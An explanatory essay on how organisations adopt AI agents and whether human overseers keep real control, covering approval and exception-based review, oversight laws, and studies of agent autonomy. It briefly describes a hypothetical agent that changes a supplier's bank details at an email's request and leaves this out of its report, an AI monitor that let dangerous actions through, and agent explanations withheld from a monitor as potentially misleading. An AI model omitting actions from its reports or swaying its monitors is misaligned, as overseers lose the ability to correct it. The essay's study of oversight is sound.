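# How organisations adopt AI agents, and when the people overseeing them keep real control

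## AI agents at work, and what it means to oversee them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can plan steps and act through tools such as email, databases or program code, as well as answer questions. Companies and public bodies are giving agents work that employees used to do, from handling customer queries to writing software and paying bills. They also assign people to check the agents' work, step in when it goes wrong and supply knowledge the agents lack. This is usually called human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. People disagree about how much control it provides, and that depends a good deal on what the overseers have to check.

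### From answers to actions

A person using a chatbot types a request, and the model returns text. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls this a request-and-response pattern, in which people keep the decisions and the follow-up work. An agent runs the whole process in software. The model receives a goal, instructions and a list of tools, then produces a call to one of the tools, such as a search of the order database. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next call. This continues until the task ends or somebody stops it, without anyone having to look at the steps in between.

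Older automation also acts without a person at each step, and accounts departments have used it for decades. For example, a script might pay any invoice that matches its purchase order and put the rest in a queue. A programmer wrote every branch of it in advance, so an auditor can read the code and work out what it will do with any invoice. An agent has no such list of branches. If an invoice lacks an order number, the agent may search old emails, find a likely order and pay the invoice, but it might have done something else had one email been slightly different. A supervisor cannot predict from the code what an agent will do, and so has to test it and watch it. Bandara and colleagues likewise describe agents as probabilistic and adaptive, and complain that engineers waste effort trying to specify every behaviour beforehand. Their guide draws on their own deployments and argues for more of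 them, so it is better evidence of how practitioners think than of how well agents perform.

There is also more to check with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot's wrong draft harms nobody until someone uses it, so the person reading it has a chance to catch the mistake. By the time someone reviews an agent's work, an email has already gone out, and a payment may be hard to get back. The supervisor needs to check whether the agent had permission for the action, whether it acted on the right record, and whether anyone can undo the result. The supervisor also needs to check the steps the agent took along the way. For example, an agent may accurately report that it has paid 38 invoices, but leave out that it also changed a supplier's bank details because an email asked it to. A supervisor who reads only the report won't see that change.

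### How far adoption has gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, reports an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, run from 4 May to 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, a stage beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Far fewer respondents reported scaled agents in any single function. The highest share was in IT, at 12% of all respondents. The share who credited AI of any kind with some contribution to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

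Each of these answers is one person's account of a whole organisation, and that person is often senior. Of the respondents who used AI in their own work, 654 held C-level posts (chief executive, chief financial officer and the like), 424 were other executives or senior managers, and 195 had no managerial rank. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. Tinkoff and colleagues judged the samples of the two years similar enough to compare, so the rise at large organisations is probably real, but the levels reported for each year are less reliable.

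Official statistics give lower figures, though they count AI of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms, based on a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses and a response rate of around 10%. Two-thirds of the adopters said they used AI solely to augment tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

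*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three American surveys from late 2025. Their estimates of adoption ranged from 18% of firms to 78% of the labour force, the latter being the share who work at a firm that has adopted AI. Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is whether a survey counts firms or workers, since most firms are small and most employees work for large ones. But according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the Census firms by employment raises their figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The rest must have other causes, and Allen lists some possible ones: the wording of the questions, how substantial a use has to be before people report it, what the respondent knows, and the pressure on senior leaders to say that they use AI.

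Surveys of workers come a little closer to measuring delegation. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed American adults said that AI now handles at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. But a firm can count as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), which covers firms in the New York Fed's regional surveys, found that more than 60% of service firms use AI, with use concentrated among a small share of their workers. None of these adoption rates measures how many actions agents take, how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person reviews the actions beforehand, or how often that person rejects them.

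### Context, stewards and reviewers

Managers tend to see AI agents as more like coworkers than tools. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 2,102 people in spring 2025 and found that 76% held this view. Only 10% agreed that AI systems in their organisation had decision-making authority at that point, while 35% expected it within three years. As the study points out, this creates a difficulty for organisations, which own an agent as they own a tool but have to supervise it as they would a worker because its outputs are so unpredictable.

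The comparison with a coworker misleads in one respect. A new colleague picks up how a place works by spending time in it. An agent has only what someone has put into its instructions or memory, and what its tools can reach. Everything that it must know about an organisation in order to act rightly there is its context. (Engineers also use the word for the text that a model receives at one time, which is a narrower thing.)

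Some context is in written rules: the company pays no invoice without a delivery note, and two managers sign anything above £10,000. Some is in unwritten norms, such as paying one-person businesses early in December or ringing a certain client before sending bad news by email. Some is history, such as when a supplier overcharged three years ago and promised a discount to make up for it, or when a department tried a cheaper courier and had to apologise to half its customers. Context also includes knowing which of two conflicting policy documents is current and who may waive it.

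An agent can probably read only the knowledge that an organisation has written down. Bandara and colleagues argue that informal rules, exceptions and judgement gained through practice rarely reach formal documentation, and that agents built without them work well in ideal scenarios but fail in real ones. They draw this from experience and do not test it, but it is plausible because people who change jobs often have to learn things that were never written down.

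People oversee an agent in two roles. A reviewer checks the agent's proposed actions or finished output. A steward is responsible for the agent's context, and for correcting or stopping the agent. If an agent handles payments, for example, a reviewer deals with one payment at a time, while a steward who adds a missing rule changes how the agent handles every later payment of that kind. One person can hold both roles, and in a small firm probably will.

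### An invented example: 1,000 payments a day

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a chain of garden centres uses an agent to read incoming invoices, match them to orders and propose supplier payments. The agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, of which 20 are wrong.

One of the 20 is a payment of £14,200 to a compost producer. The company's written policy forbids paying for goods without a delivery note, and none is on file. Anyone who has the policy and the record open can see the mistake without knowing anything about compost or the producer. A simple script could also catch it.

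Another is a payment of £6,300 to a pottery that has supplied terracotta pots for years. The order number matches, the delivery note is there, the price is right and the bank details have not changed. But two winters ago, after several loads arrived cracked, the company's buyer and the pottery's owner agreed by phone that the company would hold each invoice until the buyer had opened the crates. Neither wrote it down. This week's crates are still shut, and a third of the pots inside are broken. The buyer would question the payment immediately, but even a careful reviewer at head office would see no reason to, because the agreement isn't in the records.

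### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person assigned to oversee those 1,000 payments may still not control them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, gives the most usable account of what else control requires. It defines the purpose of oversight as reducing risk and presents four conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for a person to do that.

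The first is causal power, which means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who merely watches lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace routinely ignores. At the garden centres, a clerk who sees the list of payments after the bank has sent the money has no causal power over those payments.

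The next condition is epistemic access, which means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The head-office reviewer is entitled to refuse the payment to the pottery but has no way of knowing that it should be refused, so the condition fails for that payment. The same reviewer easily meets it for the compost invoice. Access to the relevant knowledge can therefore vary from case to case even when the person, the screen and the job description stay the same.

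Self-control, the third condition, means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. Lack of sleep or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The fault there lies with the job, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A clerk who has already looked at several hundred correct payments that day is in much the same position.

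The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the person wants to reduce the risk. The paper's starkest example of failure is a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns the system's high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also weaken an overseer's intention to reduce risk. A hiring manager who has to keep the process fair and invite the strongest candidates may find that the two duties conflict. Overseers who must file a report each time they overrule the system may let a doubtful output through because they have no good explanation ready. If the garden centres judge their clerk by how many payments go out before five o'clock, the clerk has a reason to approve the compost invoice even after noticing the missing note.

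Several pressures affect more than one condition. A reviewer who is short of time may be unable to find out what is wrong or, in extreme cases, even to press the button. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and Sterz and colleagues list it as a threat to every condition except causal power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, uses the same four conditions. It adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

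Sterz and colleagues offer the four conditions as a definition and did not run an experiment to test whether people who meet them stop more errors. They call effectiveness a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. They also count a person's knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, so checking that condition requires looking at whether wrong actions get stopped, which an organisation chart does not show.

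Sterz and colleagues argue that the definition's first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a reviewer who could not have known about the cracked pots is not morally responsible for the payment, even if the reviewer approved it.

People hold three competing views of what those overseeing an agent should do: approve each consequential action before it takes effect, review only the exceptions that reach them, or maintain the agent's context. An objection to all three is that human oversight often serves mainly to decide who takes the blame. Supporters of the three views disagree on five questions. Do reviewers notice when the agent is wrong? Can anyone write down an organisation's context and keep it current? Do reviewers have the time, authority and reason to object? Do organisations keep the people and skills that oversight needs?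 And does the way organisations introduce agents change the outcome?

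## The case for human approval, and the charge that it only shifts blame

Under the approval model, a person must accept each of an agent's outputs or actions before it takes effect. Supporters want this for consequential actions, such as paying money, deleting records, refusing a benefit or dismissing an employee. Few people want it for everything an agent does, since some actions, such as searching an order database, are harmless.

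### Why a person should decide

Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo. If the garden centres pay the compost producer £14,200 for goods that never came, they may have to sue to get the money back. A claimant who loses a benefit by mistake may fall behind on the rent long before an appeal succeeds. Checking payments beforehand also delays the correct ones, but most suppliers can wait a day. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the moment before an output takes effect as the critical window for preventing harm. It also warns that checking only a sample of decisions afterwards may miss mistakes in the rest.

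Another argument is that people are entitled to have a human being decide certain things about them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, himself a critic of oversight laws, explains the reasoning in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He writes that judges, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to circumstances the rules did not foresee. An algorithm that follows fixed rules can do only the first. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. The point about fixed rules is weaker for agents, because an agent can respond to an unusual letter from a claimant more flexibly than the scoring tools Green had in mind. But someone facing dismissal may still reasonably want to put their case to a person who can be persuaded and who has to live with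 the decision.

Approval also gives the organisation a named person who answers for the action. A company cannot discipline an AI agent, and a court cannot question one under oath. If a manager has signed for a payment, an auditor knows whom to ask about it. Knowing this gives the manager a motive to check it carefully before signing.

The case for human approval doesn't require reviewers to be very good. Suppose the garden centres' reviewers stop only 8 of the 20 wrong payments each day and refuse no correct ones. Whether that justifies their wages depends on the size of the payments.

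### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to hire and dismiss workers, score people's credit and decide who gets public benefits. An agent that only pays suppliers would normally fall outside that class. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

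Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 comes closest in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, which normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For most other uses, an organisation could in principle let a system act alone, as long as its overseers can understand it and step in.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

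Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In guidance that Green quotes, European regulators rule out a "token gesture" of involvement and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

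In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules. It lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The UK regulator's 2020 guidance had already warned that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a person has "rubberstamped" it. In the United States, California's governor signed a ban on AI-only firing decisions on 30 September 2026.

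### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

None of these laws requires a company to have a person approve changes to its own software. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule after a series of failures, but the company denies it.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had an interruption to one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. The Financial Times blamed an AI coding agent. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It still added mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack reported that Amazon did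 not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website within a week, and one of them kept customers from checking out for six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that more senior engineers would now have to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, which cites the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. She adds that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety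 reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures covered roughly 335 systems.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says that AI wrote none of the code involved and that the reports of new approval requirements are false. The evidence for the senior sign-off comes from leaked internal documents, which the company contradicts. The only added approval Amazon confirms is the peer review introduced after the December incident.

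A sign-off might not have prevented either failure. If the employee's account of December is right, a second engineer might have stopped the agent, but so might a role with narrower permissions. In the March incident that involved AI, a person already stood between the tool and the website, and followed the tool's advice. A more senior engineer would have helped only if they had known the wiki was out of date or checked whether it was.

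### Green's two objections

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches provides the intended protection.

A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest to get around. On a literal reading, any nominal human involvement satisfies it, so it may encourage rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without a check that could have led to a refusal. A right to human review after the event leaves people who have already been harmed to find out about the right and pursue it.

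Green argues that real discretion does not solve the problem either, because people use it badly, accepting wrong advice and overruling good advice. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green does cite one study with a contrary result, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors. None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and he finds little evidence that their usual remedies, such as explaining the algorithm to the overseer, make people better at spotting its mistakes.

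Green finds the same confusion in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no use if it may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway. If it is meant to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to do that.

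Green's second objection is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt a bad system. At the garden centres, the agent makes 20 wrong payments a day and reviewers stop 40% of them, so 12 get through. If having reviewers makes the managers feel safe enough to buy a cheaper agent that makes 40 mistakes a day, 24 get through at the same rate. The company is then worse off than it was with the better agent and no reviewers. Green's survey does not establish whether managers reason like this, but it does show that officials defend doubtful tools by pointing to the people who oversee them. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

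Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot look up. This limits how far the evidence applies to agents. A clerk can look up whether the compost producer's delivery note exists, and reviewers may well do better when the record in front of them shows the fault. With the payment to the pottery, though, the clerk is in much the same position as the judge.

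Green also argues that some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be wrong even if overseers caught every mistake, and that better oversight would only make those uses harder to oppose. That argument depends on a judgement about the use itself, so evidence about reviewers can't settle it.

### The moral crumple zone

Even people who think reviewers catch a fair number of errors may worry about who takes the blame for the rest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this worry its usual name in her article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, but that this protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words the EDPS quotes. The operator gets the blame because they were closest to the accident, though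 they may have had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after automated systems failed. Elish argues that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute, and that research shows such handovers worsen human performance. The designers who gave the pilots this role had far more time to think about it than the pilots had to carry it out.

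Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where the police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who told a television programme that the fault lay in "a horrible investigation". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put the tool into use.

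Amazon's statements partly fit the pattern. The company attributed both the December interruption and the March incident to "user error", although in one case the user had followed an AI tool's bad advice. *Last Week in AWS's 2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary on the two statements, compares the first to firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning. But Amazon named no individual in the statements. It also conceded that its systems had let the March error spread further than it should have, and it announced changes to its safeguards and internal guidance. It would have had less reason to make changes if it had simply found a scapegoat.

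One of the main attractions of approval is that a named person answers for each action, but that person is also the easiest to blame unfairly. A manager who signs for the compost payment without opening the record deserves some of the blame, while a manager who signs for the pottery payment does not. An investigation that checks only who signed will treat them the same.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

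The EDPS also warns against making operators scapegoats, and its paper lists twelve assumptions that lead people to trust oversight too much. The paper offers no legal interpretation. Its examples are mostly well-known failures, which show that an assumption can be false, but not how often it is.

Two of the assumptions concern the technology. One is that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, but in 2016 a Tesla driving on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The other is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, which it can do only if it detects that a case is unusual and has a way to hand it over. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was part of a British health service, missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks and gave inappropriate advice instead.

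Contrary to common assumptions, automation can affect human judgement, and a decision can be automated in practice even when a person supervises it. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Police officers in Durham had the final say on whether a suspect went to a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the category that a risk tool had assigned. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone when operators rely on it this heavily.

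Some overseers also lack the authority to decide. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the method. Others lack a workable way to override a system. Advisers in Poland's job centres could in theory change the category an algorithm gave each jobseeker, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

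The EDPS disputes the common belief that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone. Its counterexample is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override software that pushed the plane's nose down. The EDPS describes this as overreliance on automation, although in its own account the pilots distrusted the software and lacked the training to deal with it. The EDPS also doubts that explanations improve oversight, since a simple explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. And it rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to catch them, but many of the doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it.

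The remaining assumptions are about the overseers. Organisations assume that overseers know what to do, but judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of violence between partners. They assume that overseers can do the job, but the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone. They also assume that overseers want to reduce the risk. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff sent welfare recipients automated debt notices without proper review, because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

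### Making organisations prove that approval works

A defender of approval can accept nearly all of this and reply that these organisations never had to show that their overseers could stop a mistake. Airports already test for this. Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique for overseers of other systems. The garden centres could do the same by slipping wrong payments into the queue and making sure they never reach the bank. This would give them a catch rate, the share of wrong cases in a reviewer's queue that the reviewer stops.

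Auditors learn more from planting errors than from counting how often reviewers agree with a system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, or the system may usually have been right. An auditor who plants an error knows in advance that agreeing with the system is wrong. The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, and that two people assess critical cases independently. It cites the scholar Johann Laux, who would require organisations to justify each system in a detailed report, publish tests of how well their oversight performs, and give people a way to challenge them in court.

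Green doubts that training and better design can completely solve the problem, though he says how much they could help is an open empirical question. He proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all before adopting one. Green would ban some uses outright. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement might even make the results worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

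If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency must also show by experiment that they can do the job it gives them. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such studies are quick, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. The agency must publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body before it uses the algorithm, and monitoring would continue after launch. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar approval procedure since 2018, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

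Green and the defenders of approval nearly agree about testing. Green would presume that oversight fails until the agency shows otherwise, and he wants its leaders to be held responsible for choosing the system, whatever the reviewers do. A private company has no city council to review the evidence. Its board could do it, but a board that stands to gain from the savings is less independent, and workers' representatives or a regulator would probably ask harder questions. The EU AI Act will require oversight to be effective but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

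Planted errors also test reviewers only on the mistakes somebody has thought of. A test designer at the garden centres' head office would certainly include a payment with no delivery note, but would be unlikely to think of one like the payment to the pottery. The reviewers could therefore stop every planted error and still approve that payment.

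## The case for reviewing only exceptions

Under the exception model, which some sources call escalation, the agent acts alone and a person sees only the cases referred to them. Its supporters want people to set limits on what the agent may do, watch the results and deal with the few cases that need judgement, rather than approve each step. At the garden centres, 980 of the agent's 1,000 daily payments are correct, so a clerk who approves every payment spends most of the day confirming correct payments. A clerk who saw only 30 would have time to open each record and ring the supplier, though this helps only if the wrong payments are among the 30.

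### Limits, referrals and reversals

The company starts by limiting what the agent can do. For example, it might let the agent pay only suppliers already on its books, and never let it change their bank details. Then it decides which payments need a person's approval. The simplest trigger is an amount, such as any payment above £10,000. Another is a fixed rule, such as no payment without a delivery note. Ordinary software can apply both without relying on the agent, and either would hold back the £14,200 payment to the compost producer.

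Novelty can also trigger a referral. A supplier's first invoice or a price twice as high as last year's may be correct, but both deserve a look. The company can also have the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain, for instance when an invoice could belong to either of two orders. This covers cases nobody wrote a rule for, though a system can miss them, as Babylon Health's symptom checker did.

None of these triggers would hold back the £6,300 payment to the pottery, because nothing in the records looks unusual. The clerk could therefore stop every wrong payment in the queue, a catch rate of 100%, while other wrong payments go out unreviewed. To account for those, the company also needs the referral rate for errors, which is the share of all the agent's wrong cases that reach a reviewer. It can estimate this rate by checking a random sample of the payments that went straight through, as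 long as the people checking know enough to recognise a mistake.

It also matters who receives a referral. No company would ask its buyer to look at 1,000 payments a day, but it could send the buyer three. If the buyer had asked to see every invoice from the pottery, the exception model would have sent that payment to the one person who knew about the cracked pots, rather than to an approval queue at head office. The person also needs the authority to refuse, and the payment has to wait until they answer. If it goes out automatically after two hours, a buyer who is busy that afternoon may not see it in time to stop it.

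The reviewer should see the invoice, the order and the reason for the referral, not just the agent's summary, because a persuasive summary could mislead them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for writing software. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit code within its project freely, because programmers can review and undo those edits. A second model checks riskier actions before they take effect. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from this second model because a persuasive one could lead it to make a bad decision.

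If the second model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and alerts the user. In Anthropic's tests, the second model let some dangerous actions through, often because it identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

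The exception model also depends on being able to undo actions, because most take effect before anyone looks at them. The garden centres could hold each payment for a day before releasing it to the bank. After that, they would have to ask for the money back or deduct it from the supplier's next invoice. If a third of the pots arrive broken, a deduction may settle the matter, since the pottery wants to keep its customer. But someone has to connect the broken pots with a payment already made, so supporters of the model also want people to watch results, such as supplier complaints and differences between stock and payments.

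### The Stanford study of 51 deployments

The figures that best support the exception model come from *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries. The study included only live systems that teams had relied on for at least three months and that had produced a measurable benefit. Each case drew on at least one structured 60-minute interview with the executives or project leaders involved, supplemented by company documents. The methods section dates the interviews to between August 2025 and February 2026, but the chapter on agents puts the data collection a year earlier. The discrepancy matters because agents changed a great deal in that year.

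The chapter on oversight sorts the cases into three groups. In the escalation group, the AI system handles at least 80% of the work alone and people review only exceptions or a sample. In the approval group, people approve the system's work. In the collaboration group, people and the system work together throughout each task. The median productivity gain was 71% in the escalation group and 30% in the approval group.

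At a food delivery company in the study, an agent fully handles 90 to 95% of complaints about missing or wrong orders, and a mistaken refund costs about as much as a meal. Doctors have to approve every clinical note an AI system drafts, because the notes are legal documents. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that companies usually choose escalation for high-volume tasks with recoverable errors, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Some or all of the difference in productivity may therefore come from differences between the tasks.

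The study's breakdown by type of work shows the same pattern. Average gains were 80% in field service and 66% in clinical documentation, where approval was typical, and 50% in claims processing, where escalation was typical. But the breakdown gives only one typical arrangement for each type of work, so it can't show what would happen if a company moved a task from approval to escalation. A fair test would run both arrangements on the same task, ideally with cases assigned at random.

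The sample of 51 deployments also leaves out failures, so it would not include an agent that a company let act alone and then withdrew after a serious mistake. The interviewers did ask about earlier attempts, and 61% of the projects had followed at least one failure, but the medians describe only the deployments that worked. The companies reported the gains themselves and measured different things. One construction services company's figure of 30% was a projection over three to five years.

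The study also compares deployments by type of system, and the 71% figure appears there too. It was the median gain for the ten agentic deployments, in which the system completed tasks of several steps without human intervention. The median was 40% for what the study calls high automation, where the system handles more than 80% of the work and people review only exceptions or final outputs. It was 22% where a person worked with the system and reviewed or approved each output. High automation almost matches the definition of escalation, yet its median was well below the escalation group's 71%. The most likely explanation is that the escalation group includes many of the agentic cases. If so, the exception model's lead depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases. That lead is 41 percentage points in the chapter on oversight, but only 18 when high automation is compared with the systems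 whose outputs people reviewed.

Productivity is also a poor measure of control. In one of the study's cases, a logistics company uses an AI system to read the more than 100,000 repair invoices it receives each year and enter them in its accounts. The work used to take seven employees and now takes two. The system is 85% accurate, and the company's president had told the developers that 80% would be "perfect for us". If the figure counts whole invoices, about 15,000 a year are wrong, and the case study does not report how many of those anyone corrects. The company may still have made a sensible choice. But if it dismissed the last two employees, its measured productivity would rise again even though nobody would be left to catch mistakes.

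The study does show that exception models can run in ordinary businesses for months and that the businesses are pleased with the savings. It also indicates that these models fit where the successful agentic deployments did, in work with high volumes, clear criteria for success and correctable errors. Pereira and colleagues also cite a McKinsey survey in which 65% of the companies that got the most from AI had defined when a person must validate its output, compared with 23% of the others. This is a correlation too, but it suggests that successful companies think about where they need people to check AI's work.

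### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies how people choose to supervise an agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch on full auto-approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

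Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed.

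The same figures could come from growing complacency. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic writes that users accept 93% of permission prompts and that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. As with the Spanish police officers who followed VioGén, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. But users who are tired of the prompts have a reason to switch them off that is unrelated to skill.

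The rise in interruptions does not rule out complacency either. Users who approve each action can object by refusing permission, but once they switch off the prompts, they can object only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and the total number of objections could have fallen. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder, reporting the same figures, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

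The number of interventions can't show whether people are supervising skilfully or have become complacent, because a good supervisor of a reliable agent would rarely intervene. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Researchers could test for complacency by planting the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how many each group catches. Without such a test, the study is good evidence that people move away from approving each step, but only weak evidence that they supervise better afterwards.

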